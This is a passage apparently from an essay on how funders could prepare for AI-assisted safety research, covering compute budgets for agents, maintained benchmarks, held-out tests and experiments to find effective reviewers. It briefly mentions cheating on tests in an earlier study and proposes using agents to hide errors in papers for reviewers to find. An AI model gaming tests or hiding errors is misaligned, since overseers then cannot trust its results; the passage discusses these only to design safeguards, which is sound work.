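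The effect is probably small. In the formula with a five-year average, postponing dangerous AI by two weeks raises the chance of being in time by less than 1%, and the wait may postpone it by less than two weeks, because capabilities researchers can keep using the previous model. Researchers at OpenAI turned to other models in a similar way in August 2026, when the company, for security reasons, restricted where they could run its Astra model. In the training work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but extra use of other models made up for about 85% of the decline. A longer wait would give safety researchers a bigger lead but cost the company more.

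### What a funder could prepare now

Computing budgets are the easiest thing to prepare, since a funder can move them from one agenda to another overnight. By August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. A seed team of 12 would need $1.8m a year at that rate. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage each used over $7,000 a day, or over $1.75m a year. These figures cover only the agents, and experiments on large models would also need chips. A team whose grant pays only for salaries and offices could not use most of what agents offer.

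Measures take longer to prepare because experienced people have to design them, and they also need maintenance. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need adjusting for each model as their tasks become too easy. A funder would therefore do better to pay a small group to maintain the measures for several promising agendas than to give one-off grants for new benchmarks. The group could also find out early which agendas have no good measure, since agents are unlikely to help much with those yet.

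A separate organisation should hold back some of the tests, so that neither the agents nor the team running them can see the questions. It should also strictly limit how often anyone can submit a method, since looser limits didn't stop the cheating in the April study. A held-out test could also speed up funding, because a funder could approve an expansion in advance and release the money once an independent group had confirmed the result. If that cut the funding stage from six months to two weeks, and staffing and research were already ten times faster, the total delay would fall from 11.4 months to 5.9, including four months for adoption.

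Reviewers are harder to find, so a funder could start by learning what makes them effective. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. This would show which errors get through and which review methods catch the most. They also suggest giving agents the notes and code from partway through a research project and comparing their progress with that of the original researchers. The project's outcome would already be known, but too recent for the agents to have seen in training.

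A third proposal would test whether non-experts using AI could ease the shortage of senior people. They would judge questions that experts can already answer, so that the organisers could check their judgements. If they did well, funders could hire reviewers from a much larger group and keep the experts for questions with no known answer. If they did badly, funders would know to pay experienced reviewers to stay available before the agents' results began to accumulate.
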